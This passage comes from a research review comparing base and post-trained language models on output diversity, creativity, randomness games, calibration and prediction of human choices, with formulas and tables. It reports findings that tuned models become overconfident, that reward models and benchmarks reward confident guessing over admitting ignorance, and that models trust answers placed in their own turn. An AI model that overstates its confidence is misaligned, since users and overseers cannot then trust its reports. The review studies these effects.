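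DivPO uses the same loss function as DPO, so its results show that the choice of preference pairs causes part of the collapse. Training that always contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest leaves out every other good answer. The problem can worsen when the model generates its own training examples, because less varied output means less varied examples for the next step. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this setting made DPO's collapse more severe but improved DivPO's results.

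### Whether the loss is necessary

Some loss of variety is necessary, since part of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Suppose only A and B in the example are acceptable. The reference model's four answers have as much variety as 3.6 equally likely ones. Filtering out the two unacceptable answers reduces this to 2.0, a loss few users would mind.

Preference training can make a model lose good answers along with bad ones, but the mathematics does not require this. The loss depends on training choices, such as a weak KL penalty, a reward that includes raters' preference for familiar answers, and preference pairs that contrast only the best and worst answers. Changing the reward or the pairs increased some kinds of variety without lowering quality scores. Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow output either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds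 that models can be more or less diverse than the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring their diversity closer to that of the data in both cases.

Most of the avoidable loss therefore looks like a result of current training methods, though the evidence that it can be eliminated is weaker. The training remedies have been tested on small models and mostly on short outputs, and MARA did not restore variety in meaning on creative prompts. Developers have also had little incentive to look for better remedies. As Lanchantin and colleagues point out, a model can do well on the usual measures, such as accuracy and win rate, even if it gives the same good answer every time.

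## Creativity and unpredictability

Researchers usually define creativity as novelty together with value, even if that value is only the pleasure of reading the work. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) add surprise as a third condition in *Creative Preference Optimization*, because an idea can be new and useful but still predictable.

Neither randomness nor diversity is enough to meet this definition. A program that types random letters produces pages that are all new and all different, but worthless. A fair die is completely unpredictable but never produces anything new. Diversity isn't necessary either, since a model that answers every request for a poem with the same brilliant and original poem has no diversity, though the poem is creative. Making a model more random is also a poor way to make it more creative. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite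 earlier research in which a higher sampling temperature was only weakly related to how novel people found the text, and more strongly related to incoherence.

A study of unpredictability can still be informative, since a writer whose every line is easy to guess is unlikely to surprise anyone. But drawing conclusions about creativity from unpredictability requires a further inference, which only some studies of base and tuned models make.

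### Random numbers

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It tests the base version of Llama 3.1 against four tuned versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. None of the four went through RLHF in the strict sense. Three come from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe: SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning (Tülu-Full). The fourth is Meta's Llama-Instruct, which combines SFT, DPO and rejection sampling.

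In the simplest test, each model had to name a random integer from 0 to 10. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers per model and measured how far the counts were from an even spread:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

If the draws were truly random, each of the eleven numbers would appear about 136 times and χ² would average about 10. The tuned models' χ² values were roughly ten times those of the base models, or more. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. Every 70-billion-parameter model spread its answers less evenly than its smaller counterpart.

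The tuned models' narrower probabilities do not fully explain why their answers were less evenly spread than the base model's. West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until their next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The tuned models' answers were still less evenly spread, apparently because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

The results changed when the models wrote ten numbers in a row. With 8 billion parameters, the base model's numbers were again the most evenly spread, with a χ² of 13.9 against 52.3 to 129.1 for the tuned models. With 70 billion, the three Tülu models scored 18.3 to 22.9, more even than the base model's 29.2, while Llama-Instruct scored 43.6. However, numbers can appear about equally often without being in random order. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and none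 only about once in 650 sequences. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as expected from random draws, but every tuned model's sequences most often had none. People also avoid repeats when asked to make up random sequences.

A follow-up by one of the same researchers suggests that the base model's advantage depends partly on the prompt. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tried 100 wordings for each of 15 random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number. When the task was to choose a digit, one wording led a base model to favour 7 and another led it to favour 1. A base model's randomness therefore varies with the wording, and a test that uses only one may make the model look more or less random than it usually is.

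After SFT, all 100 wordings of the prompt produced nearly the same probabilities, which closely matched those the base model gave for one of the wordings. DPO and the final training stage then moved more probability onto the numbers that were already more likely. This held in both model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, although the measure of concentration failed for integers from 1 to 500, where there are many more possible answers. In these tasks, at least, most of the uniformity across prompts comes from imitating examples during SFT, before any training on preferences.

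### Games against an opponent who can see the odds

West and Potts also tested unpredictability in two games where it helps the player. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's probabilities before each round and played the move that beats the model's most likely one. If a model plays rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 and scissors 20, the program plays paper. The model then wins 20 per cent of the rounds and loses 50, for a net score of −30. A perfectly random player would score zero.

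In hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. A random hider would escape in six of seven rounds, for a net score of 71.4. The table gives the net scores in percentage points.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
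| Tülu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column. In hide-and-seek with the 70-billion-parameter models, the program found the base model in 24.5 per cent of rounds and Llama-Instruct in 69.0 per cent. In the same column, Tülu lost 44.8 points at the SFT stage, another 36.4 at DPO, and only 3.4 at the final stage. In rock-paper-scissors, it lost more at DPO than at SFT.

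This is partly because the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often are. The base models did not consistently show this pattern.

These scores describe a worst case, since few real opponents can read a model's probabilities. A model that can run code can also play perfectly by calling a random number generator. The games are good evidence that tuning makes a model easier to predict, but they don't measure creativity, because hiding well requires no novelty.

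### Four-line poems

The poetry test comes closer to measuring creativity because people judged the results. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and Tülu-Full write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each contest compared five poems from each model on one topic. In separate tasks, crowd workers saw two poems at a time and chose the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. A statistical model then used 60 of these choices to rank the 15 poems in each contest. The table shows how many contests each model won.

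| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu-Full | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all three models had been equally likely to win, the base model would have won all four originality contests only about 1 time in 81. Its advantage is therefore probably real, but the winner of any single contest is uncertain because each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest.

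The base model's advantage is in its best poem, not its average one. West and Potts compared the models this way because people typically judge art by its best examples. Suppose a tuned model's five poems all score 6 out of 10 for originality, while the base model's score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. The base model wins because of the 9, although its average is only 3.8. This is a useful measure for a poet who will generate twenty drafts and keep one, but a poor guide to the poem someone gets by asking once.

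The samples suggest what the raters were responding to. The coffee poem that won for originality describes how caffeine acts on the brain's receptors. All five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems open with either "Rich aroma fills the air" or "Steaming cup, aromatic delight", and all five contain the phrase "lifting fog". A rater who saw several of these may have found each one less original because of the others, in which case the contest partly measured diversity. (The study's main text credits one of the five to Tülu-Full, so someone may have swapped the labels of the two tuned models, but this would not affect the base model's results.) The base model's winning poem about sleep imitates the style of a nineteenth-century poet and uses the word "thy". It was original compared with the other fourteen poems, ten of which came from the tuned models, but it might not have seemed original in a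 poetry anthology.

Of the three models, the base model wrote the poems that raters liked least, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across all the poems, preference rankings had a correlation of 0.34 with rankings for pleasantness and −0.08 with rankings for originality. Training on choices like these would slightly reward pleasantness but not originality. This would push a model in the same direction as raters' bias towards familiar text, though the two problems are separate.

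The test results also don't show how often base models fail to follow instructions, leaving the user to discard the output. West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length from each model, and they used only the 70-billion-parameter models because these were much better at the task.

### Invented customers

An earlier study, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It defines creativity as diversity of wording and meaning, without considering value. The study compared the seven-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version. Each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

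| Feature | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | many | three |
| Ages | under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Gender | about 80% male | nearly all female |
| Average length of review | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Tone, from −1 to +1 | −0.75 to 0.97 | almost all close to +1 |

The chat model's simulated customers all loved the coffee machine, so a company would learn little from their reviews about what could go wrong with it. The base model's reviews varied more, but its customers were not a realistic sample either, with four men for every woman and some children under ten. Nobody rated the reviews, so the study can't show whether the extra variety was useful.

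Mohammadi also had each model complete "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between completions, based on the words they shared, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, whose answers fell into four groups. When he inserted "She was not" after the opening sentence, the chat model returned to one of its usual accounts of the computer scientist's life. He compares these accounts to attractors, the states to which a physical system returns after a small push. The experiment clearly demonstrates mode collapse, but readers may want the same answer every time from a short factual biography.

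Mohammadi showed in one model family that post-training can remove a great deal of variety. He attributes the loss to RLHF, but Llama 2's chat version also went through SFT, and he had no checkpoint from between the two stages. Results from Samanta and colleagues, and from Karouzos and colleagues on OLMo 3, give reason to suspect that SFT caused part of the loss.

### One original answer and many similar ones

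An answer can be original even when everyone else gives it too. In *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, Wenger and Kenett (2026) separate an answer's originality from its similarity to other answers by giving people and models the same creativity tests. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), describes 102 people and 22 models. The main statistical comparison included seven of those models, each from a different developer.

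The study used three standard creativity tests. In Alternative Uses, respondents suggest creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and write up to 20 more, each prompted by the one before. In Divergent Association, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The study measured originality as distance in meaning, for example between an object and its proposed use, and variety as the distance between the answers of different people or different models.

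| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more similar to one another than people's answers were. On the Alternative Uses task, this gap in variety shrank but did not disappear when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, to rule out a shared style of phrasing. Telling the models in a system prompt to give bold, novel answers, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised variety from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

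The originality scores are less trustworthy than the variety scores. When a system prompt told the models to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless", they still scored 0.702 on Alternative Uses, no lower than the human average. A score that hardly changes under such an instruction is a weak measure of originality. It also does not measure value, because a suggested use for a fork can be far from forks in meaning and still make no sense.

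Wenger and Kenett list only finished assistants, with no base model for comparison, so their results can't show whether post-training made the answers similar. The same is true of the Artificial Hivemind study's results.

### Stories

Four lines are too few to show whether a model can develop a character or avoid an obvious ending. No human study from 2026 appears to have compared base and tuned versions of the same model on longer fiction, so the available evidence comes from automatic measurements of stories that are also quite short.

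Nik Khah and Bahreini collected 1,389 very short stories from the training stages of OLMo 2 and Zephyr, both with seven billion parameters. They measured predictability with the base model of the other family, which read each story and assigned a probability to every token that came next. The average surprise per token is

S = −(1/N) · Σ log p(next token)

Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, scored 2.105, which means that the reader gave the actual next token a typical probability of about 12 per cent. After SFT, the score fell by 24.9 per cent to 1.581, a probability of about 21 per cent. After DPO, it was 24.0 per cent below the base model's. OLMo 2's scores were 9.2 per cent below its base model's after SFT and 7.0 per cent below after DPO. By this measure, the stories became more predictable during SFT, and preference training did not make them any more predictable.

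A less predictable story is not necessarily better, since grammatical errors also make text less predictable. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable and found that this broke some of them. Models write more predictably than professional writers, according to *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), which used short stories from *The New Yorker* and writing workshops as a human benchmark.

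Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether language models could tell a story from the same words in random order. When asked which text was "better", every model passed. When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed, but every tuned model failed. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better, but researchers need to run a check like this before relying on a language model instead of human readers to judge creativity.

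Some developers of writing tools avoid assistant models. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) starts from a base model, Ministral 3 14B Base. It argues that assistants learn to be direct, explain ambiguity and avoid misleading the user, while a novelist often has to do the opposite. A detective story, for example, has to leave some things unexplained until late in the book. The argument is reasonable, but the paper does not compare its model with a matched assistant version. The base model was also not entirely raw, since it still solved about half of a set of school mathematics problems after training only on books.

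Fine-tuning can also improve prose. *Fabula* (2026), a study of a writing tool, describes a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which leading models, fine-tuned on the works of particular writers, produced short prose in their style. Judges with master's-level training in creative writing, who did not know which texts came from a model, considered the results successful. Imitating a known author is not originality, but the experiment suggests that these models are not limited to the usual chatbot style.

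### Training for originality

If preference training makes models less original because raters prefer pleasant answers, asking raters to judge creativity instead might help. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested this with more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological creativity tests. At least two people rated each response for creativity. From the English responses, the researchers made 42,058 preference pairs, in which the preferred answer was the one rated more creative.

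They also changed the DPO loss, multiplying the loss for each pair by a weight that depends on the preferred answer:

w = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the developers set the four coefficients λ. With all four at 1, a preferred answer that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has a weight of 3.0, and one that scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9 has a weight of 1.5. The first pair therefore counts twice as much in training, although the second answer scores higher on quality, the last of the four. Weighting by surprise alone would favour gibberish, but every preferred answer here was written by a person and rated as creative by others.

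On automatic measures, the resulting models were more novel, diverse and surprising than GPT-4o and other assistants, with little loss of quality. This is partly to be expected, because the training weights and the tests used the same formulas for those three properties. But ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without the extra weights, also did better than the existing assistants, which is stronger evidence that preference training can make a model more original when the preferences are for originality.

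The human evidence is limited to one task, sentence completion, in which participants made 320 comparisons of answers to four prompts. If these were spread evenly, each of the five new models was compared with each of the four baselines 16 times. Participants preferred the version with weights for novelty, diversity and surprise to all four baselines, including GPT-4o and the Llama model it started from. Adding the weight for quality made the model slightly less successful.

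Ismayilzada and colleagues call their starting models "base models", but both are instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral. The experiment shows that further training can make an assistant more original, but not whether the result is more original than the base model the assistant came from. The new models also seemed more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt did not ask for them.

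## Calibration and the prediction of human behaviour

The proportions among a model's answers can carry information. Suppose the evidence leaves a question open, so that answer A is right in 60 per cent of such cases and answer B in 40. Pretraining pushes a base model to give A a probability of 60 per cent. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer instead favours always answering A, which scores 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.52 for answering in the 60 to 40 proportion (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

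The same conflict arises when a model predicts whether people will do A or B. Human text includes bluffs, grudges and minority opinions, and a model trained on approval may become less likely to reproduce them. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers more accurate while making its probabilities a worse guide to how confident it should be, or to what people will do next.

### What calibration measures

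A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 75 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | acc_b − conf_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin, and conf_b is their average confidence. If the same model gives 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets 55 right, the gap in this second bin is 5 points and the ECE is 10 points.

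A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. A model that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25 per cent confidence has an ECE near zero. Researchers therefore often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence have a Brier score of 0.21. If the model had reported 75 per cent, its actual accuracy, the score would be 0.19. It could lower the score further only by answering more accurately or by giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

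The best-known comparison comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. The base model was highly calibrated and the tuned model significantly less so, although their average exam scores were about equal.

Kadavath and colleagues had already linked RLHF to poor calibration in 2022. The simplest repair is to change the temperature. Suppose post-training cubes a base model's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, turning 60 and 40 per cent into 77 and 23. Setting the tuned model's temperature to 3 restores the original figures. A single temperature works only if post-training has sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on every question. Changing the temperature also leaves the order of the options the same, so it can't help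 if post-training has moved a wrong option to the top.

### Why pretraining produces calibration

Nobody trains a base model to report its confidence, so its good calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy improvement unused. Suppose that a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70 per cent on a class of questions where that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. If the alternative takes the remaining probability, the average pretraining loss on the answer is

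−0.6 · log 0.7 − 0.4 · log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the probability to 60 per cent reduces the loss to 0.673. A model trained for a long time on a vast corpus should learn such a simple correction, if it can identify which questions belong to the class.

For answers of more than one token, the model must be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to answer "Paris" before it chooses a wording, such as "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument and support the others with weaker theorems and experiments. They sampled many answers to each question, had another language model group them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

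Tuned models were not well calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The second result fits the theory, because a model can't easily predict its answer to a problem before working through it. It also means that a base model's calibration depends on how people use it, so keeping the original weights doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

The reward in RLHF doesn't correct miscalibration, since it depends on the answer and not on whether the answer's probability was accurate. The reward model may even make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*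 (2026), a position paper, evaluation also encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of success earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

### How much calibration current models lose

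Earlier comparisons usually tested the base model with plain text and the tuned model in its chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of the template by testing each tuned model on MMLU in both formats. The table gives accuracy in per cent and ECE in points.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain text | ECE, tuned with template |
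|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, the new weights added 13.1 points to the ECE and the template added another 2.7. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 58 per cent of the questions right and had an ECE of about 42 points, which is what a model with that accuracy would score if it were completely certain of every choice. The Brier scores also worsened in all six pairs, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy. The comparison covers all of post-training, not RLHF alone.

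Because the base model is better calibrated, its signals can also be used to correct the confidence of its tuned version. *BaseCal* (2026) does this without needing questions with known answers, but the method requires access to the base model.

The change also appears when questions are reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases and found that wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers. The base model was already well calibrated on single paraphrases, and combining several did little to improve its calibration.

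This result and Samanta and colleagues' finding that SFT made a model's random choices nearly the same for every wording can both be true, because they measure different things. If a tuned model always gives the same answer to a given wording, and its answer changes for only a few wordings, then all of its variation comes from the wording, even though its answers vary little overall.

### Asking the model how sure it is

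Users of a chatbot often can't see its probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that asking tuned models works better than reading their probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which the confidence figures that models stated tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate how people talk about certainty.

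Their own tests show that asking models for their confidence doesn't close the calibration gap between base and tuned models. They asked the model about each of the four options in turn and measured its confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when asked whether the option was correct, a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". With every method, each tuned model in its chat template had a higher ECE than its base version. For stated percentages, the average ECE was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the tuned ones.

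Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave every option 95 per cent confidence would have an ECE of 70 points. The tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 71. These figures show that a tuned model may endorse whatever answer it is shown, but they don't refute Tian and colleagues, because they include confidence in wrong options that the model would never have chosen itself.

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on whose turn contains it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and measured the model's confidence. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on the method. Simple sycophancy would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. Moving the answer into the user's turn lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 26 points and required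 no retraining. The models had not necessarily written the answers in either condition, so the assistant's turn itself seems to raise confidence.

### When ten samples give one answer

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes:

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

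Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. H is about 0.90 if ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, and zero if all ten fall into one group.

This method fails when a model repeats the same answer whether or not it has learned the right one. For example, it might give the same right answer ten times to one question and the same wrong answer ten times to another. The entropy is zero for both questions, so entropy alone can't show which answer to trust. A base model that had learned the first answer but not the second would probably have given varied answers to the second question.

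In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens. Liu uses the term more narrowly than usual, to mean a loss of usable uncertainty. A tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times. For 40 per cent of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. On a subset of 200 questions, the rate was 28.5 per cent for the tuned model and 1.0 per cent for its base version.

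The rate depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring letters, a method that would group "the seeds are safe to eat" with "the seeds are not safe to eat". Grouping by embeddings raised the rate on the full set to 79 per cent. A stricter test, which grouped answers only if they implied each other, gave 6 to 9 per cent on the subset.

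Answer length also affects the share of questions whose answers all fall into a single group. The main tests cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, the share fell from 32 per cent at 40 tokens to 8 per cent at 200, partly because long texts rarely overlap as much. In another run, on 200 questions, the share was still 33.5 per cent at 200 tokens.

The problem is also far from universal. Only 5.5 per cent of questions collapsed to one group in a tuned Llama model with three billion parameters, and 1.0 per cent in a tuned Mistral model with seven billion. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO because, in the Zephyr recipe, the number of collapsed questions out of 200 rose from zero in the base model to three (1.5 per cent) after SFT and eight (4.0 per cent) after DPO. But the average number of groups fell about equally at both stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. In the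 Tülu 3 recipe, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT and recovered to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. These numbers are better evidence that the loss varies with the recipe than that DPO causes it.

When a tuned model's answers don't vary, its token probabilities can still contain some information about whether those answers are correct. Liu tested whether the entropy of these probabilities was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On questions where the answers all fell into a single group, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the figure was 72 per cent. Keeping only the half of the mathematics answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent. But keeping the shortest half raised it to 96.0 per cent, so on this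 test entropy added nothing to a count of tokens.

### Predicting people in repeated games

Matching the probabilities of human text should also help a model to predict human choices. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 base models and their tuned versions, from 23 model families. West and Potts had measured how easily an opponent could predict a model. Here the models had to predict people, who made 10,050 decisions in four kinds of game:

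- In bargaining, two players took turns to propose how to divide a sum that lost value each round. The person accepted or rejected each offer (1,788 decisions).
- In persuasion, a seller described a product of varying quality in each of 20 rounds and profited from every sale. The person decided whether to buy (3,180 decisions).
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged prices. The person could accept, reject, or trade with someone else for no gain (1,182 decisions).
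- In repeated matrix games, 195 people played ten rounds each of two classic games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes (3,900 decisions).

The participants played against language models or strategies derived from one. Nobody told them this in the first three games, but in the matrix games they knew they might face either a person or a machine.

For each decision, the model read the rules and the history of the game up to that point. The researchers took its probabilities for the possible decisions d and computed

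p_accept = p(accept) / Σ p(d)

They then calculated the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between these predictions and what people did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. They also tested two settings without any history: 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and 1,001 choices between two lotteries. The table gives the wins for base and tuned models.

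| Setting | Base : tuned, after filtering | Base : tuned, no filters |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 : 4 | 100 : 20 |
| Persuasion | 32 : 4 | 87 : 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 : 1 | 94 : 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 : 13 | 99 : 21 |
| All four repeated games | 213 : 22 | 380 : 100 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 : 57 | not reported |
| Lotteries | 28 : 62 | not reported |

In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received their chat template. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the template. The wording of the request also made little difference. Across ten wordings in bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. One wording was an instruction to predict what a participant had decided, so mistaking the question for a request for their own choice doesn't fully explain the tuned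 models' losses.

The pattern also changed within the games. In the first round, before there was any history, tuned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8.

### How far the filters and the correlations can be trusted

The base models' lead of 9.7 to 1 depends on two filters, and falls to 3.8 to 1 without any filters. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair of models from a game if either model gave less than 80 per cent of its probability to the allowed decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. About half of the 480 comparisons failed one of these tests. The first filter is reasonable, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities means little, and many tuned models gave almost no probability to a plain yes or no in the persuasion game.

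The base models' advantage is much less certain in persuasion than in the other three games. The paper reports that they won significantly at every filter setting, but its table includes results such as 39 wins to 28, which chance could easily produce.

Correlation doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. Suppose people accept three kinds of offer 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time. A model that predicts 1, 2 and 3 per cent has a perfect correlation with these rates, although its predictions are far too low. The study therefore shows that base models better track which decisions are more likely, but not that their probabilities are accurate.

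Tuned models may also score lower on this measure because their predictions are overconfident. A model that ranks every offer correctly but gives nearly all of them a probability close to 0 or 1 can have a lower correlation than a less confident model with the same ranking. Comparing only the rankings would show how much this matters. Overconfidence is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in bargaining the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions and the tuned version had −0.36. The tuned model therefore tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people refused than to offers they accepted.

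Win counts also don't show how large the differences are. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games. No model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, so even the better model in each pair was a modest predictor. The pairs are not independent, because 32 of the 120 come from Alibaba's Qwen family, but excluding Qwen makes the result more lopsided, at 131 to 7.

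### Norms or memory of earlier rounds

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions from what people do to what they should do according to norms. This makes predictions more accurate for one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people often behave roughly in line with theory, but less accurate for games with many rounds, where people retaliate, build reputations and bear grudges. This pattern also counts against the idea that tuning simply damaged the models, which would have made them worse everywhere.

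They support this reading by comparing people's choices and the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

The weak point is that "norms" here covers both behaviour people approve of and the equilibrium of a game. Raters probably approve of cooperation and fairness, but the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other. Tuned models won 57 to 14 on games of that type, and a general lean towards approved behaviour doesn't obviously explain why. They may instead have become better at recalling textbook game theory, a possibility the researchers also raise. The researchers measured closeness to equilibrium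 only in the one-shot games, so the claim about norms in repeated games is inferred from which models won.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for a different explanation in *Spectrum Tuning*. They tested whether models could use examples in the prompt to adjust their predictions, for instance by predicting a person's next survey answer from their previous ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons across three model families and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill with examples in the prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

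If tuned models are worse at learning from a particular person's earlier choices, they should fall behind as soon as a game has a history, and they did so from the second round on. This explanation doesn't require a preference for norms, though both may contribute. Researchers could separate the two effects by shuffling the history to see whether the base models lose their lead, or by checking whether the tuned models' errors tend towards generous and cooperative choices. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but too few models gave usable predictions.

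### Opinion surveys and the recovery of distributions

Survey questions about opinions have no single right answer, so a model that simulates a population has to reproduce the spread of opinion. Shapira and colleagues cite two studies that found tuned models do this poorly. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF narrowed a model's opinions towards those of particular groups. Suh and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models were much worse than base models at predicting opinions when given no examples.

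Sorensen and colleagues measured the same problem with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities P and the human answers Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ · (P + Q)

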